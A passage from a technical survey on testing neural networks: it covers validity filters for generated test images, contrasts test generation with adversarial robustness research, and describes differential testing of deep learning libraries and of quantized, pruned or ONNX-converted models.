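| DAIV | 40 | 55 | 216 | 603 |
| SelfOracle | 29 | 66 | 107 | 712 |

Over these 914 images, DAIV matched human judgments 70 per cent of the time and SelfOracle 81 per cent. A filter that accepted everything would have matched them 90 per cent of the time, because people judged most of the images valid. On handwritten digits, neither filter rejected any of the images that people had judged invalid.

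The main objection to the filters is that they discard the rare inputs a tester wants, and the valid images they rejected support this objection. MNIST digits have black backgrounds, and DeepXplore's changes often made the background lighter. People could still read most of these digits, but DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 valid ones and SelfOracle rejected 60. Similarly, a filter trained on sunny roads might reject every picture of fog, although a tester would want to know how the car steers in it. Rejecting unusual images makes more sense when the system will only receive familiar ones, for example from a fixed scanner in a factory.

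These filters also can't detect when an image's correct label has changed. A 5 that has been altered into a convincing 6 still resembles the training data, so it passes. Both filters accepted all the house-number images that Sinvad generated, though hardly any had kept their original label. A tester who relied on the filters would therefore have favoured one of the generators that found the fewest real errors.

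### How adversarial robustness research differs

Researchers in machine learning security also alter inputs to make networks fail, but they usually set a precise limit on the change. In a typical PGD attack, the search looks for

max over δ of L(h(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here h is the network, x the image, y its label and L a measure of the network's error. The condition means that no pixel may change by more than ε. The two fields differ on five points.

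| | Test generation | Adversarial robustness research |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find faults | Find the worst error within a stated bound |
| Allowed changes | Fog, blur, lighting, rotation or newly generated images | Any change within the bound |
| Measure of success | Number and variety of failures, or coverage | Accuracy that remains under attack |
| Usual baselines | Other generators and random changes | The strongest known attacks |
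| Use of the failures | Inspection and retraining | Training against the attack |

The bound makes attacks easy to compare, because two attacks on the same network with the same ε can be judged by how far they reduce its accuracy. Test generators are harder to compare because they may add different kinds of fog. But the bound is a poor match for everyday changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, it excludes a photograph that is 0.2 brighter all over, yet allows a faint pattern of noise that no camera would record.

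The fields also disagree about what to do with a failure. Wang and colleagues point out that fixing a bug normally improves an ordinary program, but retraining a network on its failures may not improve it. They therefore value a test by how much it should help in retraining. Their method, RobOT, searches for altered images on which the network's error is close to the highest possible within the bound. They measure accuracy under two standard attacks and report a 67 per cent increase in robustness, well above the result for DeepGini, an earlier method. This is how security researchers measure success, and it does not show that a network becomes more accurate in fog.

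### Direct comparisons with attacks and corruption benchmarks

Standard gradient-based attacks have generally outperformed coverage-guided test generation in direct comparisons. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, found that the attacks were better both at finding errors and at making networks more robust through retraining. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same outcome in a replication. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested that coverage-guided tools seemed to work because they searched for adversarial examples, which are common throughout the space that coverage criteria divide up, rather than because coverage itself helped.

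Those results don't make the generated tests redundant. The replication also found that training against gradient attacks did not repair the failures that coverage-guided methods had exposed, so the two kinds of test evidently find different weaknesses. This supports using a wider range of changes, but it does not show that coverage is the best way to choose them. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and Bagherzadeh, 2021) argues that coverage may also be ineffective for choosing among natural images.

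Testing researchers reply that attacks are the wrong standard. Kim and colleagues distinguish security testing from functional testing, which checks whether a network works on the inputs it will normally receive, and they criticize coverage studies for concentrating on adversarial examples. Vekariya and colleagues reject tight limits on pixel changes because such limits would exclude weather, motion blur and changes in lighting.

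Generated tests can be compared with corruption benchmarks, which apply a fixed list of effects such as fog and blur to every test image at set strengths. A generator that uses similar effects should find failures that the fixed list misses, or find failures with less computation. The *FuzzInsight* results don't show whether it does. Retraining raised accuracy on new fuzzed images by 77.5 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by only 0.4. But the search keeps only images that the original network gets wrong, so the starting accuracy was close to zero, and the retrained networks had already seen the same kinds of alteration. A fairer test would retrain one network on the generated failures and another on the same number of randomly corrupted images, then compare them on corruptions that neither had seen.

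## CRADLE and its successors for testing deep learning libraries

Once developers confirm a bug in a deep learning library, they can fix it by correcting the faulty code, but not by retraining the model. Such bugs are hard to find because nobody knows which numbers a network with millions of weights should output for a given picture, and the picture's label does not supply them.

*CRADLE* (Pham, Lutellier and colleagues, 2019) got round this by running one trained network on several libraries. It used Keras, which at the time let developers describe a network once and run it on Google's TensorFlow, Microsoft's CNTK or Theano. Each of these, together with the code that connects it to Keras, is a backend. Unlike DeepXplore, CRADLE keeps the weights the same, so the outputs should differ between backends only by rounding.

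### The distance between two outputs

CRADLE runs the network on a set of labelled inputs, once per backend, and records any crash. It then compares the backends in pairs. It leaves out training because two training runs can give different results by chance.

For a classifier, the comparison depends on how highly each backend ranks the correct label. If the label has rank r among the backend's guesses, the backend's score is

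σ = 2^(5 − r) if r ≤ 5, and 0 otherwise,

and the distance between two backends is D = |σ₁ − σ₂|. In one example, a network running on TensorFlow correctly labelled a photograph "petri dish", which scores 2⁴ = 16. On CNTK the same network labelled it "analog clock" and did not list "petri dish" among its top five guesses, which scores 0. The distance is therefore 16, the maximum. Had CNTK ranked "petri dish" third, its score would have been 4 and the distance 12. Pham and colleagues treated two backends as inconsistent if even one image had a distance of 8 or more.

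This measure can detect bugs that a comparison of accuracy would miss. One network for recognising dog breeds had the same accuracy on TensorFlow and CNTK, 29.9 per cent for its first guess and 64.4 per cent for its top five, although a bug in the CNTK backend was changing its answers for individual pictures. But the measure ignores some disagreements. If one backend labels the petri dish "clock", the other labels it "bucket", and neither has "petri dish" in its top five, both score 0, so the distance between them is also 0. Comparing the first guesses would reveal the difference without needing labels.

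Networks that output a number, such as a steering angle, need another measure. CRADLE calculates each backend's mean absolute error, δ, and then

D = |δ₁ − δ₂| / (δ₁ + δ₂).

If the recorded angle is 0 and the backends return 0.4 and −0.1 radians, the distance is (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.6. A more serious weakness is that the distance doesn't reflect how far apart the backends' outputs are. If they return 0.4 and −0.4, the distance is 0 even though they steer in opposite directions. If they return 0 and 0.00001, the distance is 1, the highest possible value, even though rounding could explain the difference.

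### Tracing the layer where the outputs part

The function that caused a difference in the final output cannot be identified from that output alone. The network that misread the petri dish called backend functions 781 times in one run. CRADLE takes the input with the largest distance and records the output of every layer on both backends. It then calculates δ_L, the mean absolute difference between the two outputs of layer L.

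Later layers inherit any difference from earlier ones, so a large δ_L does not mean that layer L is at fault. CRADLE therefore looks for a sudden increase:

R_L = (δ_L − δ_pre) / (δ_pre + 10⁻⁷).

Here δ_pre is the largest difference among the layers that feed into L. Suppose the outputs differ by 0.000001 before a layer, by 0.002 after it and by 0.003 after the next one. R is about 1,800 for the first of these layers and 0.5 for the second, so the first is the one to examine.

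CRADLE highlights the quarter of the layers with the highest values, which can still be a long list in a large network. Pham and colleagues concentrated on the first highlighted layer, which contained the faulty function for four of the seven bugs they traced this way. For a fifth bug, the faulty function was among the highlighted layers. For the other two, the highlighted layers were only related to the eventual fix, though they helped the researchers understand the bug.

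In the petri dish example, the bug was in batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's numbers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread. The correct divisor is √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The CNTK backend used √variance + ε, and moving one bracket fixed it. With ε = 0.001 and a variance of 1, the two divisors are 1.0005 and 1.001, a difference too small to notice. With a variance of 0.0001, they are 0.033 and 0.011, so the faulty version returns numbers about three times too large. The bug changed the classification of 580 of the 5,000 test photographs enough for CRADLE to detect it.

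### What CRADLE found

Pham and colleagues tested 30 trained networks on 15 versions of Keras. They found 361 cases in which a network gave inconsistent results on two backends under the same version. CRADLE merged cases with the same pattern of distances, which left 104. The researchers traced these by hand to seven bugs, spending one to two hours on each bug. They could therefore count the faults that caused the disagreements, which was not possible for DeepXplore's results.

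Another of the seven bugs was in Theano's average pooling, which replaces a small window of numbers with their average. At the edge of a picture the window can extend into a border of zeros, and Theano counted those zeros. A window containing 4, 4 and two border zeros therefore gave 2 instead of 4. A third bug, in the TensorFlow backend, shifted the picture slightly when the border was added. Labels cannot be used to determine which backend is wrong. Despite this bug, TensorFlow correctly labelled a picture of bananas, while CNTK, which did not have the bug, labelled it "tennis ball".

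CRADLE also found five bugs that caused crashes, for a total of twelve, none of which Keras's own tests had detected. Only three of the twelve were new. The researchers had tested old versions of Keras, and counted a bug as fixed if they found the repair in a later version. Nine bugs were fixed by that standard, and at least six of those were already known.

Pham and colleagues report no false positives, but they had chosen the distance thresholds to avoid them on the same networks, which makes the result less impressive. They did check that the thresholds held up across five subsets.

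### Five kinds of comparison

CRADLE relied on Keras to run the same network on several backends, but Keras later dropped support for multiple backends for some years. Other testers compare different pairs of computations.

Many tools run the same operation on a computer's main processor (CPU) and on its graphics processor (GPU), which need separate code. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (Naziri, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, Centaur. In one case, Centaur called a TensorFlow function that normalises images and gave its beta setting a negative value. The CPU returned an ordinary result, but the GPU stopped with an error requiring beta to be at least 0.01. PyTorch returned the same result on both processors, so the researchers attributed the fault to TensorFlow rather than to the NVIDIA software that both libraries use. The comparison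 does not determine whether TensorFlow's GPU code should accept the negative value or its CPU code should reject it.

A tester can also compare ordinary execution with compiled execution. PyTorch normally runs each operation as it reaches it, but its torch.compile function first translates the program into a faster form. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program with its own rule for when two objects are equal, such as when they hold the same number. Python applied this rule in ordinary execution, but the compiled program used Python's default, which treats two separate objects as different even if their contents match. The compiled program then gave a wrong output without any error message.

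Comparing one library with another can reveal bugs that affect the CPU and GPU alike. *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (Duan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared functions in seven libraries with a tool called XAMT. One of these functions computes the inverse of the error function, which is common in statistics. For the largest 32-bit number below 1, TensorFlow returned infinity instead of the correct result, about 3.83. The researchers reran 50 of their cases on both a CPU and a GPU, and the results agreed every time, so a CPU–GPU comparison would have missed all 50 with those inputs.

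Two libraries may also share code. Duan and colleagues ran Keras on top of TensorFlow, so an error in TensorFlow could appear in both and go unnoticed unless a third library produced a different result.

Testers can compare different calls within one library that should return the same result. EAGLE, a tool from 2022, uses 17 rules to build pairs of programs that should return the same output. It detected 20 bugs in TensorFlow and PyTorch, nine of them new. DeepREL, from the same year, searches a library for functions that should behave alike. For example, PyTorch's clamp and clip functions both limit numbers to a given range, so they should return the same result for the same arguments.

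These rules have to be necessary properties, as in any metamorphic test. One PyTorch bug made compiled multiplication depend on the order of the two numbers. The tool TransFuzz applied the test for this bug to fmod, which computes the remainder of a division. A correct fmod violates the copied relation, because 7 divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, while 3 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 3. A later check in TransFuzz discarded the test.

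The last comparison concerns gradients, which a library needs for training. The library derives them by the rules of calculus, but a tester can approximate the gradient of a function f at x by moving x slightly in both directions:

f′(x) ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h.

In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, who built TransFuzz, report a wrong gradient in PyTorch's hardswish function. Hardswish equals x(x + 3)/6 for x between −3 and 3, 0 below that range and x above it. Its gradient can be checked against the approximation (f(x + h) − f(x − h))/(2h). At x = 1 with h = 0.1, this gives (0.7517 − 0.5850)/0.2 = 0.833, which matches the exact value of 5/6. At x = 3, where the slope changes abruptly from 1.5 to 1, the approximation gives about 1.25, so a mismatch there would not prove a fault.

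### Rounding and tolerance

All of these comparisons have to allow for rounding. A standard 32-bit number stores 24 binary digits, so from 16,777,216 (2²⁴) to twice that value it can represent only even whole numbers. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer cannot store 16,777,217, so it rounds to 16,777,216 and loses the 1. Both calculations follow the rules of computer arithmetic. A GPU can add the same numbers in a different order from a CPU because it divides a long sum among many small processors, and a compiler may also rearrange the sum. In the CRADLE experiments, Theano and CNTK never gave exactly the same output, but the differences were at most about 10⁻⁵.

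Duan and colleagues accept differences of up to 0.001. This suits numbers near 1 but not very large or very small ones. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers around one million are 0.0625 apart, so even the smallest possible rounding difference would count as an inconsistency. At the other extreme, a function that returned 0.0009 instead of 0.00001 would pass, although its answer was 90 times too large. PyTorch's allclose function uses a tolerance that grows with the size of the numbers:

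|a − b| ≤ A + R · |b|,

where the tester chooses A and R. This handles both extremes better, but no sensible choice would accept 0 and 1 as equal, so the sum above would still produce a false positive.

Most of the inconsistencies XAMT found do not depend on the exact tolerance. When Duan and colleagues rechecked their 68 inconsistent outputs at ten times the tolerance, 60 still counted as inconsistent. Many involved infinities, missing values or outputs of different shapes. In one, a single undefined value in the input made JAX, Google's numerical library, return a matrix filled with undefined values.

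Developers and testers do not always agree on what counts as rounding error. Naziri and colleagues reported a PyTorch function whose CPU and GPU results differed by about 1.07 × 10⁹. The developers rejected the report (issue 158208), saying that the two processors use different numerical libraries, LAPACK and cuSOLVER, whose floating-point results can be expected to differ. Naziri and colleagues maintain that the report was not a false positive.

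The size of the difference does not show whether it is a bug. Around 10¹⁶, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 × 10⁹, apart, so two results of that size could differ by this amount in the last binary digit alone. Small rounding errors can also grow when a calculation divides by a number very close to zero. If one processor computes 10⁻⁹ and the other 2 × 10⁻⁹, dividing 1 by each gives results that differ by 500 million. Still, the testers have a point, because a user who receives such a result with no warning may reasonably want to know that it is meaningless.

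Even experts may need time to decide whether a difference is a bug. TransFuzz found that PyTorch's ordinary and compiled versions of a function used in language models gave different gradients, and the report passed all of TransFuzz's automatic checks. PyTorch's developers first marked it as high priority, but after several rounds of discussion they concluded that the compiler's optimisations had caused an acceptable numerical difference.

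### Making test programs

CRADLE used existing networks, which call only some of a library's functions and mostly in ordinary ways. LEMON (2020) produced more variety by altering existing networks, for example by adding or removing layers. Muffin (2022) built networks from scratch. LEMON and Muffin both test how operations work together, but each layer has to accept the output of the previous one, which limits the arguments a tester can try.

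FreeFuzz (2022) calls functions one at a time. It collects working calls from open-source programs and changes their arguments. Starting from real calls helps because random arguments often fail immediately. For example, PyTorch can't add a 3 × 4 table of numbers to a 2 × 4 table, so a test that tries this exercises only the code that checks the input.

NNSmith (2023) generates networks for testing compilers, which need whole programs to optimise. To make the layers fit together, it expresses each operation's requirements as equations and inequalities and uses a constraint solver to find values that satisfy them all. It then uses gradients to search for inputs that do not produce infinite or undefined values, which could spread through the network and make its outputs useless for comparison.

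Language models made it possible to generate test programs without writing such rules. TitanFuzz (2023) prompts a model to write programs that use a given function and then to vary them. FuzzGPT gives the model programs that triggered earlier bugs and has it write similar ones. WhiteFox gives a model the source code of a compiler's optimisations so that it can write programs that should trigger them.

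Many of the resulting programs are invalid. In the experiments by Naziri and colleagues, only 43 per cent of TitanFuzz's PyTorch inputs met the requirements of the function under test. Centaur addresses this by combining a language model with a constraint solver. The model proposes formal rules for a function's arguments, Centaur discards rules that known valid inputs contradict, and the solver generates new inputs that satisfy the remaining rules. About 98 per cent of Centaur's PyTorch inputs were valid, but it covered only slightly more of the library's code than TitanFuzz, and its coverage did not differ measurably from that of ACETest, which derives its rules from the source code.

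TransFuzz starts from 7,466 old PyTorch bug reports. A language model extracts from each report what went wrong and how a program could detect it, and TransFuzz then looks for functions with a similar purpose to the buggy one. One report concerned a function that checks whether an NVIDIA GPU supports a certain number format. On a computer without such a GPU, the function stopped with an error instead of returning "False". Using this report, TransFuzz found that the equivalent function for Intel GPUs returned a wrong result. The PyTorch campaign generated 35,909 test programs and cost 89 dollars in model fees.

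XAMT finds corresponding functions in different libraries by matching their names, using a list of synonyms, and translates their arguments. It then runs each pair on one ordinary input and keeps only the pairs whose outputs agree. In principle, this could remove a function that is wrong on every input, much as DeepTest's filter could discard real failures. Duan and colleagues therefore examined all 184 pairs whose outputs disagreed and found no convincing evidence of a bug in any of them.

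XAMT then changes the inputs at random and favours changes that increase disagreement. It measures disagreement as the variance of the outputs divided by the square of their mean. If three libraries return 2.0, 2.0 and 2.3, the mean is 2.1, the variance is 0.02 and the score is 0.02/4.41 ≈ 0.0045. The inputs include extreme values, infinities and undefined values. Without these, XAMT reached only 50 of its 72 cases.

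*GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for operations that read or write the wrong part of a GPU's memory. The program uses a constraint solver to generate valid but unusual settings and runs each operation under an NVIDIA tool that monitors memory access. In one case, PyTorch calculated the number of elements to process as a 64-bit integer and then stored it as a 32-bit one. Such a conversion keeps only the last 32 bits, so 4,294,967,301 becomes 5. The GPU then wrote outside the memory reserved for the result.

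### Bugs reported, confirmed and fixed

The table lists separate totals for the bugs researchers reported and the bugs developers accepted. "Confirmed" includes bugs that developers have fixed, and a dash means there is no comparable total.

| Tool | Study | Found or reported | Confirmed | Fixed | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRADLE | Pham and colleagues | 12 | at least 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Centaur | Naziri and colleagues | 26 | 18 | 1 | 7 |
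| GPU-Fuzz | Li and colleagues | 13 | 12 | 1 | – |
| TransFuzz | Zhang and colleagues | 79 | – | – | 48 |
| Tests written by GPT-5 | Yuan and colleagues | 23 | 15 | – | – |
| XAMT | Duan and colleagues | 72 | 25 | 23 | 4 |

Developers had not yet decided on 41 of XAMT's 72 bug reports, including all 27 to MindSpore and 11 of the 12 to PaddlePaddle, so an unconfirmed report is not necessarily wrong. Keras's developers confirmed and fixed all seven bugs reported to them, and TensorFlow's developers confirmed all five of theirs. Overall, developers confirmed 35 per cent of the reports, but 81 per cent of the 31 that had an outcome. The share of reports that describe real bugs could lie between these figures, or outside them if the undecided reports differ from the rest.

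Developers confirmed 18 of Centaur's reports but had fixed only one when Naziri and colleagues wrote their paper. Many of these bugs appear only with arguments that few users would try, so the developers may well have given other work priority.

The tools also count bugs differently. TransFuzz's total of 79 bugs includes 19 crashes in MindSpore, which Zhang and colleagues submitted in only two reports. Its 31 silent bugs, all in PyTorch, include four wrong outputs, one wrong gradient, and eight that don't give users wrong numbers: seven incorrect or misleading messages and one function that ran too slowly. Twelve of the 79 bugs are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, and 11 of those are crashes.

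TransFuzz also reported the highest error rate. About 29 per cent of the silent bugs it flagged were false positives. In a separate test on selected cases, its language-model check wrongly rejected about 10 per cent of the real bugs, and about a third of the cases it accepted were not bugs.

### Crashes and missed bugs

CRADLE, Centaur, TransFuzz and XAMT together found 189 bugs or inconsistencies. About a third of these (64) were crashes, which a tester can recognise without a second result to compare. The 13 bugs GPU-Fuzz found did not require a comparison either, because the memory monitor or an error message revealed them. Five of them misused memory without causing any visible failure.

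A crash is also easier to judge than a wrong output because the input does not have to be valid. Centaur generated a PyTorch call to divide two channels of an image into three groups, and the program crashed. The documentation did not rule this out, but even if it had, the function should have stopped with an error message.

TransFuzz found 25 crashes on PyTorch 2.6. Zhang and colleagues write that the best of five competing tools, ACETest, found seven, but their table lists eight for another, DFuzz. On the older PyTorch 2.2, TransFuzz found 22 crashes, two fewer than the specialised tool Pathfinder.

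Among bugs that users and developers have already noticed, crashes are even more common. Yuan and colleagues studied 123 fixed bugs in TorchDynamo, the part of PyTorch's compiler that reads the program. Of these, 88 were crashes, 7 made the program hang, and 28 gave inconsistent results. Crashes may be overrepresented in this sample, since a wrong number can easily go unreported.

Silent bugs can last a long time. Of the 31 that TransFuzz found, 23 had been in PyTorch for more than three years, and a CPU–GPU comparison could have detected only one of them.

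Duan and colleagues measured more directly what older tools miss by running FreeFuzz and DeepREL on the functions in which XAMT had found defects, excluding functions the older tools could not test. Both tools missed about 80 per cent of the defects. FreeFuzz missed 12 of 15 and found 2, while DeepREL missed 9 of 11 and found 1. One result for each tool was unclear. These figures probably overstate how much the tools miss in general, because all the defects came from XAMT, which looks for a different kind of disagreement. A fair comparison would also count the defects that the older tools find and XAMT misses.

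Other comparisons have the same problem. One compared XAMT with a version that changed inputs purely at random, using the 72 cases that the full version had found. The full version was therefore bound to reach all 72, while the random version reached 47.

Li and colleagues compared GPU-Fuzz with NNSmith on PyTorch in five runs of four hours each. GPU-Fuzz reported an average of 26 memory errors per run and no inconsistent outputs. NNSmith reported 293 inconsistent outputs and no memory errors. The tools find different kinds of problems, so neither could replace the other. Li and colleagues call each of these results a bug, but many must be repeated symptoms of the same faults, since GPU-Fuzz found only 13 distinct new bugs in three libraries. They attribute most of NNSmith's inconsistencies to numerical precision.

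Even the newest tools leave most of the libraries' code untested. XAMT executed about 25 per cent of PyTorch's lines, about 27 per cent of TensorFlow's, and an average of 26.3 per cent across all seven libraries. Doubling the time for each group of functions raised that average by only 0.1 percentage points, so longer runs of the same tests would not cover much more.

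## Comparing a model with its quantized, pruned or converted version

Developers often shrink a trained network or convert it to another format before release, so that it fits on a phone or runs faster on a server. They want the copy to behave like the original, so the pair is well suited to differential testing. Because the developers have already tested and accepted the original, its outputs serve as the reference in place of labels, and any difference counts against the copy. In DeepXplore, by contrast, a disagreement between networks about a picture did not reveal which of them was wrong.

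When a model and its copy give different answers, the original may be the one that is wrong. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists a compressed copy of the image classifier VGG-16 that labelled 88.44 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 87.48 per cent for the original.

### Rounding, pruning and conversion

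Quantization means storing or computing a network's numbers at lower precision. A common method divides the weights into groups and rounds each weight to one of a few evenly spaced values. With b bits there are 2^b such values. The code in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) spaces them between the smallest and largest weights in the group:

s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1), q = round((w − min) / s), ŵ = min + q · s.

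Here w is the original weight, s the spacing, q the whole number a device would store, and ŵ the restored weight. Suppose a tiny network scores a picture as "cat" or "dog" from two features, and a developer rounds its four weights to 3 bits. The weights run from −0.40 to 1.00, so the spacing is 1.40/7 = 0.20.

| Weight | Original | Stored number | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, feature 1 | 0.29 | 3 | 0.20 |
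| Cat, feature 2 | 1.00 | 7 | 1.00 |
| Dog, feature 1 | 0.71 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Dog, feature 2 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |

For a picture with feature values 1 and 0.4, the original network scores "cat" at 0.29 + 0.40 = 0.69 and "dog" at 0.71 − 0.16 = 0.55. The rounded copy scores "cat" at 0.60 and "dog" at 0.64, so the label changes from "cat" to "dog". If the second feature is 0.9 instead, "cat" leads by 0.84 in the original and by 0.66 in the copy, so the label stays the same. Rounding to 8 bits would move no weight by more than 0.003, which is too little to change the label of either picture.

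Pruning removes parts of a network that seem to matter little. In its simplest form, it replaces every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold with zero. A threshold of 0.3 would remove the 0.29 weight above, reducing the first picture's "cat" score to 0.40 and changing its label to "dog". Developers can also remove whole neurons, filters or layers.

Conversion rewrites a network's operations for another library or device, and is not meant to change the results at all. But the new library or device may lack an exact equivalent for some of them. For example, PyTorch can find both the largest number in a row and its position with one operation, while the ONNX format needs two.

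### Why random pictures rarely separate the two models

Tian and colleagues report that the 8-bit copies of two digit classifiers gave different labels from the originals on only 9 and 5 of 10,000 test images. For a photograph classifier, the number was 62. *TensorFuzz* (2018) reports no disagreements between a 32-bit digit classifier and its 16-bit copy on 10,000 images, and random alterations did not produce any.

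In the cat and dog example, rounding lowered the lead of "cat" by 0.18 in both pictures, but it changed the label only in the picture where the lead was smaller than 0.18. Most ordinary pictures have a much larger lead. DeepXplore's search is also poorly suited to nearly identical networks, because the two confidence terms in its objective nearly cancel and leave only a small gradient to follow.

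Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *DiffChaser*, therefore search for pictures that a network can barely decide between. Their program uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates:

1. Make 1,000 noisy versions of a starting picture, keeping the change to each pixel within a set limit.
2. Run the models on each version and calculate the gap between the two highest class scores.
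3. Stop if the original and the copy give any version different labels.
4. Otherwise keep the version with the smallest gap, replace the others by mixing pixels from promising versions and changing some at random, and return to step 2.

DiffChaser needs only the models' outputs, and it can search using one model's scores if the other's are unavailable. In the main experiment, the researchers gave each tool two minutes for each of 100 seed images. They made the quantized models by reducing the precision of either 1 per cent or all of the weights from 32 bits to 16.

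| Network | Weights cut | DiffChaser | DeepXplore | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (digits) | 1% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| | 100% | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| LeNet-5 (digits) | 1% | 95% | 6% | 0% |
| | 100% | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| ResNet-20 (photographs) | 1% | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |

Each percentage is the share of starting pictures from which a program found a disagreement. These rates depend heavily on the set-up. In its own experiment, TensorFuzz found a disagreement for 70 per cent of the digits tried, with a network reduced to the same precision.

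DiffChaser also found disagreements in models converted for phones. With Google's TensorFlow Lite, it succeeded with 98 to 100 per cent of the pictures after conversion with 8-bit quantization, and with 15, 18 and 4 per cent for the three networks after conversion alone. With Apple's CoreML, the rates were 90, 90 and 100 per cent with 8-bit quantization and 89, 85 and 100 per cent without it. Much of the disagreement on CoreML may therefore come from the conversion or the different computer rather than from quantization.

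A high success rate means that almost every picture has another close to it on which the models differ. Users may still rarely see the copy fail. Xie and colleagues do not report that anyone inspected those pictures, and a picture on which two classes nearly tie may also look ambiguous to people.

### Searching for the difference itself

DFLARE, built by Tian and colleagues, measures how far apart the two models are, whereas DiffChaser's search looks only for uncertainty. DFLARE alters one picture at a time by adding noise, changing pixels or blurring, and keeps the result if it increases the difference between the models' confidence in their shared label. When that difference hardly changes, DFLARE favours pictures that produce a new combination of outputs. It also learns which kinds of alteration have helped and uses those more often.

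The researchers tested 21 pairs of models with 500 starting pictures each and repeated the experiment five times. DFLARE turned every picture into one on which the two models disagreed. DiffChaser succeeded with 74 to 99.9 per cent of the small images, but with only 12 to 21 per cent of the larger ImageNet photographs in the three minutes allowed. On average, DFLARE ran the pair of models about 25 times per disagreement, and DiffChaser about 3,640 times. The tools also differ in how much they can alter a picture, which matters for validity. DiffChaser limits the total change, whereas DFLARE's published algorithm adds one alteration to another and requires only that pixel values stay in the normal range.

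When every copy of a model fails a test, the effort needed to make each one fail can still rank them. Tian and colleagues included copies made by knowledge distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the original's outputs. The distilled copy of VGG-16 was 87.59 per cent accurate, closer to the original's 87.48 than the quantized copy's 87.06 was. But its behaviour differed more from the original's, since DFLARE needed about 6 runs to tell the two apart, compared with 26 for the quantized copy.

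Adversarial examples are a poor substitute for these searches. Tian and colleagues generated 10,000 of them for each of three digit classifiers, and on average only 18.6 made the original and its copy disagree. They also trained a small extra network that takes the copy's output and predicts the original's label, which removed up to 48 per cent of the disagreements. This brings the copy closer to the original, even where the original is wrong.

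*DiverGet* (2022) extends the search to hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light. It found more disagreements than DiffChaser and succeeded more often. Which program found its first disagreement sooner depended on the network, and that comparison used only three images. In the experiments with *DeepHunter*, cutting the precision of more weights sometimes led to fewer errors, perhaps because the rounding errors cancelled one another.

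### Faults in format converters

ONNX is a common format that lets developers train a network in one library and run it in another. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examines 200 resolved failures in the programs that convert PyTorch and TensorFlow models to ONNX. In 112 of them the converter crashed, and in 65 it produced a model that ran but behaved incorrectly. Nearly three quarters of the failures arose in the step that replaces each operation with its ONNX equivalent.

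They then ran a differential test on models from Hugging Face, a public collection, and on artificial networks from NNSmith, the generator built for testing compilers. They compared each model's outputs before and after conversion.

| Result | TensorFlow, real | TensorFlow, artificial | PyTorch, real | PyTorch, artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in Hugging Face's own software | 456 | – | 342 | – |
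| Failed in the converter | 65 | 800 | 20 | 2 |
| Converted but would not load | 19 | 757 | 27 | 741 |
| Ran with different outputs | 9 | 220 | 11 | 100 |
| Ran with matching outputs | 1,212 | 43 | 1,361 | 881 |

Among the models that ran, fewer than 1 per cent of the real ones gave different outputs, compared with 10 per cent of artificial networks with PyTorch and 84 per cent with TensorFlow. The real models had an easier test because the researchers ran them on sample inputs supplied by the models' owners, whereas they ran each artificial network on 100 random inputs.

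Some of the mismatches may be harmless. Jajal and colleagues counted any difference of 10⁻⁷ or more as a mismatch, but neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 1 are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so outputs of that size had to match exactly. NNSmith allows differences of up to 10⁻³. Jajal and colleagues reported the mismatches to the converters' engineers but had received no reply, so the number of real faults is unknown.

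No single operation explained the mismatches, but 312 of the 320 mismatched artificial networks contained a sequence of operations that also appeared in another mismatched network and never in a matching one. This is a useful lead for PyTorch but much weaker evidence for TensorFlow, which had only 43 matching networks for comparison.

*DiTOX* (Louloudakis, 2026) tests the ONNX Optimizer, which rewrites a network to make it run faster. The optimizer crashed or produced an invalid model for 9.2 per cent of 130 well-known models. After optimisation, 30 per cent of the classification models gave different outputs, while text models were mostly unaffected. When DiTOX finds a difference in accuracy, it repeats the comparison with smaller parts of the optimisation until it isolates the step responsible. It found 15 problems, 14 of them new, in 9 of the optimizer's 47 steps and in the optimizer more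 broadly.

Having a reference also allows some repairs to be automated. In *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) converted three image networks from each of four frameworks to the other three, making 36 conversions. The group's later program, *FetaFix* (2023), compares the labels before and after conversion, then checks the converted network's inputs, weights, settings and structure against the original. Where the weights differ, for example, it can copy the originals back. FetaFix corrected 462 of 755 faults and repaired or improved 14 of 15 faulty conversions, though the improved ones still contained faults. Eleven of the 36 conversions had failed to run, so there were no outputs to compare.

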